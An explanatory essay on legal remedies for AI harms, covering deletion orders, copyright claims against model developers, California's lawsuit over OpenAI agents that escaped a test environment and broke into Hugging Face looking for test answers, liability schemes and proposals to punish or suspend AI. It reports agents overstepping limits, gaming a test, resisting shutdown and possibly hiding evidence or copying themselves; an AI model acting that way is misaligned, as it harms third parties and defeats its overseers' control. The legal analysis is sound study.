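Straub also asks how the FTC could know that a company had deleted everything. Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, but the statement doesn't show whether the company kept a copy, and a face recognition model can fit on a memory stick. Under the Everalbum order, the agency can check by demanding records and further sworn reports, interviewing employees who agree to talk, and sending investigators who pose as customers. These powers last for 20 years. The FTC also said it would publish the company's one-year compliance report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

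None of this can prove that no copy exists, but it can make a secret copy hard to use. A developer that claims to have retrained a model should have computing bills and training logs from the retraining. Investigators could also test whether the new model is suspiciously good at recognising people from the deleted photos. A large company with many employees would have trouble hiding a deleted model inside a commercial product for years, though a small company or an overseas buyer might manage it.

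### Gentler remedies

Delaying deletion protects customers and barely weakens deterrence. In the loan example, suppose the developer may run the old model for six months while it trains a clean one. If each customer can switch during a planned update for $2,000 instead of $10,000, their total loss falls from $30 million to $6 million. The developer still has to pay $50 million for the new model, and a court could also take the profits the old model earns in the meantime. A delay is harder to accept if the model leaks medical records, because people would remain exposed for six more months.

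Retraining costs less if the developer has prepared for it. One method divides the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If all the unlawful records are in one part, the developer retrains only that part's model, for about $2.5 million instead of $50 million. But the combined system is often less accurate than one model trained on everything. A developer can also add doubtful data last and save a copy of the model just before doing so.

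Without such preparation, the developer might try machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to remove the influence of particular data. Frazier and Lee (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, discuss unlearning as an alternative to deletion, along with further fine-tuning and methods of tracing which data shaped an output. Wilf-Townsend cites tests from 2024 in which unlearning generally failed to prevent privacy leaks and could make models worse at other tasks. Filters that block certain outputs are simpler, but determined users may get around them.

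| Remedy in the loan example | Developer's cost | Customers' cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion | $50 million | $30 million | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Deletion after six months | $50 million | $6 million | The old model can do harm until then |
| Retraining one part of 20 | $2.5 million | Little or none | It needs preparation, and may deter too little |
| Fine of $50 million | $50 million | None, if the developer survives | The model keeps running |

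If the model harms nobody, a fine that reflects the chance of detection would be the fairest order in this example. If it does harm people, the developer should retrain or delete it, with as much delay as safety allows. Wilf-Townsend also suggests a compulsory licence, under which the developer pays each time the model reproduces protected material. The court would then have to decide how close a copy must be to require payment, and the developer would need a reliable way to count such copies.

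Straub would publish the model instead of destroying it. The wrongdoer would lose its advantage over competitors, and society would keep the technology. This might work for a harmless invention whose training data contained nothing private. It would have been a terrible remedy in the Everalbum case, because anyone could have used a face recognition system built from photos without their owners' consent. Straub would restrict access to sensitive material, but a single leak would defeat the restriction.

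A mistaken deletion is nearly as final, because a developer later cleared on appeal would have to spend another $50 million to rebuild its model. A judge who orders deletion against a company's will should therefore suspend the order until the appeals are over, or have an independent party hold a sealed copy.

### Destruction under copyright law

Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act expressly allows a judge to order the destruction of unlawful copies "as part of a final judgment" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Deletion Is Not Infringement*, 2025). The order can also cover the "articles by means of which" someone may reproduce them, such as a printing plate for a pirated novel.

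*The New York Times* relied on this provision in December 2023, when it sued OpenAI for training models on its articles. It asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models and training sets that incorporate its work. Local News Matters pointed out that 100 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time. By early 2024, four of 16 copyright complaints against developers of generative AI had asked for models to be destroyed.

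Even if the newspaper wins, the judge doesn't have to grant the request. Courts normally apply a four-part test before they order destruction: the copyright owner must have suffered an irreparable injury, money must be inadequate to make it good, and the balance of hardship and the public interest must both favour the order. Unlike a printing plate for one pirated novel, a language model that can recite some newspaper articles has other uses, such as writing software and translating letters. Destroying it would be much harder to justify if a filter or a payment could deal with the copying.

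Courts have also reached different conclusions about whether a model contains copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. Both rulings applied national law and don't bind American judges, but a model that can reproduce a work word for word fits section 503(b) better than one that can't.

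The *Times* case was still pending in September 2026, when the U.S. government (2026) filed a statement on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The government warned that restricting the development of language models based on a mistaken view of that rule would thwart creative and scientific progress. If the court finds that training was fair use, the request to destroy the models will lose most of its basis.

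No US court appears to have ordered the destruction of a trained AI model for copyright infringement. In the largest settlement, in September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated copies it had downloaded. It did not have to destroy its models, so its customers could keep using them.

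## Making the owner answer for the AI: California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after its AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test. He wants a court to impose penalties and make OpenAI develop and test its models more safely. Like Anthropic's settlement with the authors, the lawsuit would leave the developer's models in use.

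### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. It meant to keep them in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the test's answers, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, and that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers.

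Responsibility is easier to trace here than in most AI cases. OpenAI built the agents, controlled them and ran the test, so it can't blame a careless customer. If a bank's agent had done the same thing, the bank and the developer could each have blamed the other.

### What California alleges

Bonta sued OpenAI Group, the company behind ChatGPT, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. He claims they broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims they created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

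The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI refused to give investigators full details. California also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework called for, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026).

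The 80 incidents help show that the attack was foreseeable, but only if enough of them happened before it. They are more directly relevant to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safety.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri's first point could hurt OpenAI, because a danger that every lab knows about is hard to call unforeseeable. Following normal industry practice isn't always a defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs had none at the time.

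The nuisance claim may be harder to win. Three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay California cities and counties $305 million towards removing lead paint from homes, after courts found that the companies had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. In that case the hazard was still there to remove, because the paint was still on the walls. OpenAI could argue that the intrusion is over and that the risk of future ones isn't a nuisance a court can remove.

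### What California wants

Bonta has asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the violations and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each of the 80 incidents once for each defendant, the penalty is 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive, they could cost it far more than the break-in, because a court may count every misleading communication as a violation. California courts counted roughly 240,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and set the penalty at $302 million.

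An order requiring OpenAI to isolate and monitor its tests better would do little harm to innocent users, who could keep using ChatGPT but might wait longer for new models. In September, Florida's attorney general sought a broader order to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). That would also affect businesses waiting for a better model.

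The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But civil penalties go to the government, so they won't reimburse Hugging Face for its investigation or compensate the customers whose data the agents accessed. Hugging Face and those customers would probably need to bring their own claims.

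### Why OpenAI can't blame its agents

"I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," Bonta said at a press conference (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). California had already written part of this view into law. Under Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

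The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) relied on this section when it sued OpenAI over the break-in on 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. It wants a court order against further intrusions and seeks no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

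The section removes one defence but doesn't create a new duty to pay. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. A developer that took care can also still rely on that in its defence. LASST must also show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them, and it alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind. Even if the agents' records show that the agents were aware of breaking in, a court wouldn't have to attribute that awareness to OpenAI.

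LASST must also prove an injury of its own, because Hugging Face isn't a party to the case. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that diverting staff time in this way can be enough to show injury. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting.

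### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

People seeking compensation for harm usually sue for negligence, strict liability or product liability. Bonta's suit makes none of these claims, but other cases against OpenAI do. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads negligence and strict product liability. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, includes claims of negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

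Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of ending with AI agents breaking out and doing $100 million of damage to other companies. Better isolation would cost $2 million and reduce the chance to 1%, preventing $4 million of expected damage (0.04 × $100 million), so a developer that leaves it out is probably negligent. Removing the last 1% would cost another $10 million but prevent only $1 million of expected damage. A developer that pays for the isolation and stops there has taken reasonable care, so it owes the victims nothing if the agents break out anyway.

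Under strict liability, the same developer pays the full $100 million. US courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extending it to the development of advanced AI. The developer wouldn't spend the extra $10 million to avoid $1 million in expected damages. But the rule would affect how many tests it runs, because a test worth $500,000 to the developer isn't worth running if it carries $1 million in expected damages. Skipping it is a good result if the test serves only to win a benchmark, but a bad one if the test would have revealed a danger to the public, because most of the benefit of finding that danger goes to people other than the developer.

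Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was careful. But the victim has to show a defect, and this can make the manufacturer's care relevant again. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. On the second test, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits are greater, so a developer that chose the safest workable design may win. Courts used to doubt that software was a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide go ahead against the developer of the companion chatbot Character.AI.

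| Route | What the victim must prove | Does a careful developer pay? | Could Hugging Face use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | No | Perhaps, though courts often exclude purely financial losses |
| Strict liability | Harm from an abnormally dangerous activity | Yes | Only if a court puts tests of hacking agents in that category |
| Product liability | Harm from a defect | Yes, if the product was defective | Probably not, since OpenAI was running a test and had not sold it the agents |

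Excluding financial losses can leave innocent businesses without a remedy. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local shops couldn't sue in negligence for lost income. If a break-in took Hugging Face offline for a week, a start-up that couldn't reach its models might be unable to recover its losses either.

### Europe's new liability rules

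The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. It will also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a patient could use this second presumption against the developer of a medical AI system that lacks the required means of human oversight.

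A developer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. EU member states can exclude this defence in some cases. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer, which may have to pay for a fault it couldn't have found and then try to recover the money from the developer.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for their work. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face. It wouldn't help the refused loan applicant either, because her loss is purely financial.

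The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that might have helped her. She would still have had to prove that the bank or the developer was at fault, but the court could have presumed that this fault led to the AI's decision. That link is difficult to prove when nobody can see how the system works. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. The applicant must now rely on her country's own rules, or on the GDPR's right to compensation if the bank broke that law.

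### A legal person to take the blame

Each of these routes holds a human or a company responsible. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. A manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributed to the fund could have had limited liability.

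Legal personality for AI would shield the people behind it from liability, since victims would claim against the AI's own assets or insurance and those people would owe little or nothing more. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018. In 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and declared that AI systems don't need legal personality. Delaware's plan to test a legal form for AI agents and Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" have since revived parts of the idea.

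The main argument for the shield is that a small developer could follow every known precaution and still be ruined by something its AI did. Shareholders already have similar protection, because they can lose only what they invested in a company. Victims might also benefit, because they could claim from one fund without first working out whether the developer, the deployer or the user was at fault.

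### Older models for the shield

Roman law had a similar arrangement for slaves, people whom the law treated as property. A slave could own nothing, but a master could give him a fund to trade with, called the *peculium*. Anyone who made a contract with the slave could sue the master, usually for no more than the fund contained. The master owed the whole sum if he had authorised the deal or put the slave in charge of a shop. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium" for robots.

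Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a fund of €100,000, and the agent runs up a debt of €250,000 to a supplier. The supplier can recover €100,000 at most. A Roman master could also deduct whatever the slave owed him first. If the company says that its agent owes it €60,000 for computing time, the supplier gets only €40,000. A fairer Roman rule applied when the master knew that the slave was trading with the fund. The master then had to share the fund with the other creditors in proportion to their claims, which would give the supplier about €81,000. A modern version would need that second rule, or owners would lend money to their own agents to be paid first.

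When a slave committed theft or caused injury, a Roman master could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. An innocent master therefore lost no more than the slave was worth. A master who had known about the wrong and could have prevented it had to pay in full. Handing over the wrongdoer doesn't suit software, because a company could give the victim one copy of the weights and keep another. Someone harmed by a faulty loan model would also have little use for the model.

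English law protected innocent owners less. Until 1846, an animal or object that caused a person's death was a "deodand", forfeit to the Crown even if its owner had done nothing wrong. The inquest jury valued it, and the owner usually paid that amount instead of giving it up. After a fatal railway accident at Sonning in 1841, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and its wagons. The victims' families had no right to the money.

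In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave the families of people killed a right to compensation if they could prove a wrongful act or neglect. Blameless owners no longer paid, and families still received nothing when a death was nobody's fault.

Innocent owners can still lose property this way in the United States. In 1996 the Supreme Court let Michigan confiscate a car that a man had used to meet a prostitute, even though his wife co-owned the car and knew nothing about what he had done. Four years later, Congress created a defence for innocent owners in most federal cases. Any law that allowed the state to seize an AI system would need a similar defence for a business that had bought the system in good faith.

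### How the shield affects care

Limiting an owner's liability can make accidents more likely as well as leave victims unpaid. Suppose a precaution costs €300,000 and cuts the chance of a €10 million accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents €400,000 of expected damage, so it is worth buying. But suppose the AI is a legal person with €1 million, and its owner can lose no more than that. The precaution then saves the owner only 0.04 × €1 million, or €40,000, so the owner doesn't buy it. If the accident happens, €9 million of the victims' losses go unpaid.

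Compulsory insurance for the full €10 million would solve both problems if the insurer could check whether the owner took the precaution and charge less when they did. If the insurer can't check, victims still get paid, but the owner has little reason to be careful. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI, as some already do for generative AI.

Insurance can work without legal personhood. Under a British law of 2018, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The innocent user doesn't have to pay, the victim doesn't have to sue a car company, and the manufacturer still has a reason to make the car safe. Adding personhood would mainly protect developers, including careless ones. To protect blameless developers, the law could instead limit liability only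 for those who prove that they took reasonable care, and a fund could pay the rest of the victims' losses.

### What state bans on AI personhood do

Four US states have ruled out the simplest form of the shield by banning legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since followed. Not all of these laws were mainly about AI. Utah's also denies personhood to bodies of water, plants, animals and astronomical objects, and campaigners elsewhere had been seeking legal rights for rivers and lakes.

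In these states, a developer can't escape a claim by naming its AI as the person responsible. But a ban on AI personhood doesn't settle who should pay instead. Ohio's HB 469, introduced in 2025, would go further and make owners or users responsible for harm caused by their AI. That would help victims, but it could put the loss on a small business that used a product exactly as its developer instructed.

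The bans also don't stop developers from using ordinary companies to limit their liability. A developer can run an AI agent through a company with $1,000 in the bank, and the company is a legal person even though the agent isn't. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that US law might let a founder put software in control of a limited liability company and then leave the company with no human members. Courts can make the people behind a company pay when it has too little money, but they seldom do unless those people have abused the company form. Requiring companies run by AI to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance would protect victims better than a ban on AI personhood alone.

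### When no solvent owner is left

Even a strict liability rule is useless to a victim if nobody is left to pay. A developer may go bankrupt while other people still run copies of its model, or an owner may abandon an agent that pays for its own server with cryptocurrency. California's rule against blaming the AI doesn't help in these cases, because there is no defendant to raise the excuse. The company that hosts the agent may be able to stop it, but stopping it doesn't compensate anyone it has already harmed.

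Oil companies have created a similar problem by abandoning wells. US states usually require them to post a bond before drilling, which pays to plug the well if the company disappears. The bonds are often too small, so taxpayers cover the rest. An AI owner could likewise pay a deposit when registering an agent and get the money back after shutting the agent down properly. People who abandon their systems would then bear the cost, though the deposit wouldn't affect anyone who never registered.

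A shared fund could compensate victims of those unregistered systems. In Britain, motor insurers jointly finance a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. The EU's new directive similarly lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of defective products when every liable party is insolvent or no longer exists.

Suppose a country has 10,000 registered agents, and ten abandoned ones each cause €200,000 of damage a year. An annual levy of €200 per registered agent would cover the €2 million. Careful owners would be paying for owners who had disappeared, but only €200 per agent. Without the fund, a victim could lose €200,000.

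## Punishing the AI itself: proposals for trials and deletion

A fund can compensate the victims of an abandoned AI agent, but it doesn't condemn anyone for the harm. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, has argued since 2010 that a court could convict and punish the agent itself. That would be a radical change. Alexander and colleagues found that wherever the law has settled AI's legal status, it treats AI as an object.

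### Hallevy's proposal

Most crimes have two elements, a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge. Hallevy argues that if an AI meets every element of an offence, nothing should exempt it from conviction. He compares AI to companies, which courts convict although they have no minds of their own, and finds "no substantive legal difference" between the two (quoted in Abbott and Sarch, *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

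Hallevy also adapts human punishments to machines. According to *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), deletion would replace the death penalty, and work for the public good would replace fines and community service. The scholars Rachel Charney and S. M. Solaiman criticised these substitutes as poorly thought out. Work for the public good, for instance, would amount to a fine on the AI's owner, who would lose the income because an AI doesn't own its earnings.

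Hallevy would still prosecute people where possible. An adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty of the crime, and so is someone who programs an AI to break the law. A programmer who should have foreseen the offence may be guilty of negligence. Punishing the AI therefore matters most when no person is guilty in either of these ways.

Swiss police have already seized an AI for buying drugs. In 2015 an art project gave a program called the Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and a Swiss gallery displayed its purchases. The police took the program and everything it had bought, then returned all but the Ecstasy because the prosecutor accepted that the exhibition served a public debate. The case was easy because he could have charged the people who ran the program if he had wanted to prosecute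 anyone.

### Abbott and Sarch's argument

Abbott and Sarch focus on what they call Hard AI Crime, in which an AI does something that would be criminal for a person and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. They imagine a shopping agent that buys class materials for new Harvard students. The agent learns from online discussions of engineering projects to buy radioactive material and has the material shipped to student housing, and students die. The programmers took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this. In other cases, thousands of volunteers may have written the software, or several people may each have made a mistake too small to prosecute.

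In their view, a punishment is justified if it does some good, respects the limits of justice and works better than the alternatives. They see two benefits in punishing an AI. The threat of losing a valuable system would encourage developers, owners and users to avoid dangerous ones. Convicting the AI would also give victims official recognition that what happened to them was wrong.

The main objection to punishing an AI is that it can't be culpable. It has no guilty mind, so convicting it of a crime that requires one would break the rule that prosecutors must prove every element of an offence. It also can't weigh reasons for and against an act as a responsible adult can. Abbott and Sarch offer three answers.

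They take one approach from company law, which attributes an employee's intent to the company if the employee was doing their job and acting in the company's interest. A court could likewise attribute a developer's or user's intent to the AI. But this requires a guilty human, whom prosecutors could charge directly, so it doesn't help with Hard AI Crime.

Another answer is strict liability, under which a court can convict without proof of a guilty mind. This is unjust to people because it brands the innocent as criminals, but Abbott and Sarch think it does no such injustice to an AI without feelings or interests. The law would still require a voluntary act, and it is unclear whether a machine can perform one. Legislators could get around this by imposing a duty on AI systems to avoid certain harms and punishing any breach. But a conviction without fault expresses little condemnation, which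 was one of the two reasons for punishing the AI.

The most ambitious answer is to infer an AI's state of mind from its behaviour. A self-driving car might count as intending to hit a pedestrian if it watched for ways to make the collision more likely and adjusted its course accordingly. It might count as knowing something if it relied on that information in its plans and revised them when the information turned out to be false. One hard case is a car that tries to reduce shadows on the road, because fewer shadows improve its driving scores, and hits people because they cast shadows. Abbott and Sarch suspect this would count as intentional, since the car hits people as a means to its goal.

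Abbott and Sarch think the law could punish an AI without contradicting itself. They still reject the idea because legislators would have to rewrite basic rules of criminal law and give AI some form of legal personality, which could lead people to trust machines as if they were human. AI might then gain rights, as American companies did when they won the right to spend freely on political speech in 2010. Abbott and Sarch prefer new crimes for people who recklessly design, test or use AI, together with a "Responsible Person" who must supervise each system. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems it would be the owner, then the developer if there is no owner, then the user if nobody can identify a developer.

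Their case against punishment is stronger than they suggest, because punishing an AI deters only by hurting its owner. If a court deletes an AI worth €500,000, a careful owner loses as much as if the court had ordered them to pay €500,000, but the payment could go to the victims. The Hugging Face break-in also supports their preference for human defendants, since California could sue OpenAI without proving that any of the agents had a guilty mind.

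### Deletion, retraining and confinement

A court that convicted an AI could delete it, retrain it or confine it. Confinement could mean switching the AI off while keeping its weights, or running it on an isolated computer without internet access. These sentences serve some of the five usual aims of punishment better than others.

| Aim | Deletion | Retraining | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Works on the owner, and on an AI only if it has something to lose | The same, though the owner loses less | The same, for as long as the sentence lasts |
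| Retribution | Requires an AI that can deserve and suffer a loss | Doubtful if the retrained AI is no longer the offender | An AI that is switched off notices nothing |
| Incapacitation | Complete if no copy survives | Works if the training removes the fault | Works while the AI stays confined |
| Rehabilitation | None | Its main purpose | None, but it allows time to find a repair |
| Public condemnation | Strong if people see deletion as punishment | Weak, because it resembles a software update | Depends on how long it lasts |

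Of the usual aims of punishment, retribution fits AI worst. A prisoner lives through every day of a ten-year sentence, but an AI switched off for ten years may not experience the time at all. Under a standard definition by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, punishment must involve pain or something else normally considered unpleasant. Abbott and Sarch point out that "normally" leaves room for exceptions. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, for example, wanted to go to prison, but his imprisonment was still a punishment.

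That reply assumes that the AI has interests that punishment could damage, as Breivik did. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that things can be good or bad for a plant because of how it lives and grows, and one could say the same of a machine with a function. But Joel Feinberg held that a being without beliefs or desires has no interests. If Feinberg is right, deleting today's loan-scoring software punishes it no more than scrapping a car punishes the car. A court could still convict the software as a public statement, but the sentence would affect only people.

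### What an AI has to lose

A threat can deter an AI only if the AI knows about it, connects it with its own choices and has a goal that the penalty would frustrate. Abbott and Sarch assumed in 2019 that AI systems would not respond to punishment. That assumption is less certain now because language models can explain criminal statutes and some have resisted shutdown in experiments. But a system that resists shutdown might respond to the threat of deletion by hiding evidence or copying itself elsewhere. If engineers can make an AI respond to court sentences, they can probably also train it to obey the law directly, which would be safer.

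The penalty must also leave the AI worse off than it would otherwise be. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future AI systems that can make long-term plans and whose goals conflict with ours. Humans would want to switch such an AI off or reprogram it even if it had broken no law. The AI would expect this, so threatening to switch it off for harming people would add no deterrence.

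Suppose an AI values finishing its project at 100 points and being stopped at zero. It expects a 10% chance of finishing if it cooperates with humans and a 30% chance if it attacks them, so cooperating is worth 10 points and attacking is worth 30. A law that deletes attackers changes neither number, because the AI already counts failure as zero. Now suppose a reliable law gives a cooperative AI a 90% chance of finishing. Cooperating is then worth 90 points, so the AI would give up 60 expected points by attacking.

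Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans could credibly promise AI systems the obvious remedy, a right not to be turned off, especially as the systems become more capable. Such a right would also help the AI only at our expense. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI might then offer a cure for a deadly cancer in exchange for computing power, and both sides would have a reason to stay at peace so they could keep trading.

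Property would also make fines meaningful, because a court could take something the AI owns. But money and contracts would give a hostile AI more ways to cause harm, and peace through trade depends on humans having something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein think human work will stay valuable for longer than many people expect. Even if they are right, the argument applies only to an AI with lasting goals. A program that scores loan applications would not have such goals even if it owned property.

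### One offender, many copies

Before a court can punish an AI, it must decide what counts as that AI. Ungless and colleagues ask who "the accused" would be if a system exists in several versions. Suppose 1,000 universities run the imaginary shopping agent from identical weights, and only Harvard's copy orders radioactive material.

If the fault is in the weights, deleting Harvard's copy achieves almost nothing. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies has a one in 1,000 chance of placing such an order in a given year. Deleting one copy reduces the expected number of orders from 1 a year to 0.999. Deleting every copy would remove the danger, but 999 of them have done nothing wrong, and neither have the universities that use them. Deleting them all could be justified as a product recall, which requires only a dangerous defect, but not as a criminal sentence, which requires that whoever is punished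 committed the crime.

The fault may instead be in what Harvard's copy learned on its own. If that copy stored the engineering discussions in its memory and the others never saw them, deleting its memory might be enough. Investigators would therefore have to find the fault before a judge could choose a sentence. Punishing one copy also wouldn't deter the others unless someone told them about it or included the news in their training.

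In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), Alexander and Simon contrast language models, which run as vast numbers of short-lived, overlapping instances, with a robot that thinks and stores its memories entirely on its own hardware and can't be backed up. If such a robot injured someone, a court would know which machine to put on trial, which would be harder to establish with a language model.

Retraining could also leave no offender to punish. The philosopher John Locke argued that we can hold a person responsible for a past act because he is still the same person. An AI that keeps its memories and most of its goals after retraining might qualify as a reformed offender. If making it safe means replacing nearly everything, the result is closer to deleting the AI and creating a new one. That would matter to someone who wants the offender to suffer, but not to someone who only wants safe purchasing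 software.

### What the public wants

Many people want to punish AI even though they don't expect punishment to work. Lima, Cha and colleagues tested this in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) with 3,315 US residents, and repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about harm caused in medicine or war by a human, a robot or an AI program, acting either under supervision or independently.

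Participants' desire to punish the machines averaged 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.41 for the humans. They rated the machines' awareness of their actions at only 0.54. Those who judged a machine also answered questions about punishing it, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Question about the machine | Average answer (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Would punishment satisfy retribution? | −0.89 |
| Would punishment deter it from future offences? | −0.75 |
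| Could it reform? | 0.55 |
| Should it hold assets? | −0.96 |
| Should it have physical independence? | −0.55 |

Participants wanted to punish machines but would not let them own the property a court would need to collect a fine. The researchers suggest that hope of reform may explain the wish to punish. Their data count against this, because participants who believed more strongly in reform were no more likely to want punishment. Those who expected deterrence or retribution to work did want more punishment.

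The study doesn't test Abbott and Sarch's main argument for punishment, since its questions were about deterring the machine, not its owner. It also predates ChatGPT, so people may answer differently now. Participants wanted to punish the humans and companies connected with the machine as well as the machine itself, which may be the study's most useful result for lawmakers.

Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims feel that nobody has done them justice, whether a court punishes the AI or a human in its place. They draw on the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims can't choose to feel satisfied when the punishment falls on someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. In a 2004 experiment, a computer program gave people an unfair share of a fund, and some gave up part of their own money to reduce the computer's reward, though they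 later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

Ungless and colleagues present the gap as a question for research and collected no new survey data. Deletion might not close it, because other research found that people don't see switching a robot off as inherently harmful. Victims' feelings alone would also be a poor reason for a trial. Abbott and Sarch compare punishment that merely placates an angry public to mob justice. Researchers could compare victims' reactions to a deletion, a company's apology and a payment. If the apology and the payment satisfied victims just as well, this argument for punishing AI would fail.

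### Suspend first, hold the trial later

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and others fear that rights for AI would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. In a proposal from November 2026, Alexander and Simon argue that US law could protect both AI rights and the ability to switch off a dangerous system. They don't think today's systems deserve rights, and don't recommend building systems that would. They ask what the law should do if someone builds an AI that qualifies as a person in the way a human does. A company, by contrast, is a person only because the state created it, and the state can already dissolve it.

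Their answer depends on the difference between switching an AI off and destroying it. They assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence. Suspending it while preserving its weights and current state would restrict its liberty but leave that right intact. The law already restricts people's liberty for public safety, through quarantine and the commitment of dangerous psychiatric patients. US courts decide what procedural protections someone is owed by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's interest.

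A trusted AI that isn't a person would watch the others for signs of danger and suspend a suspect immediately, before any hearing. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Because the suspect would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance would usually speak for it. The board could restore the AI or keep it suspended, and could also require retraining. Its decision could be appealed and would be reviewed at set intervals. At each review, the government might have to show that no available method could make the AI safe without damaging its autonomy.

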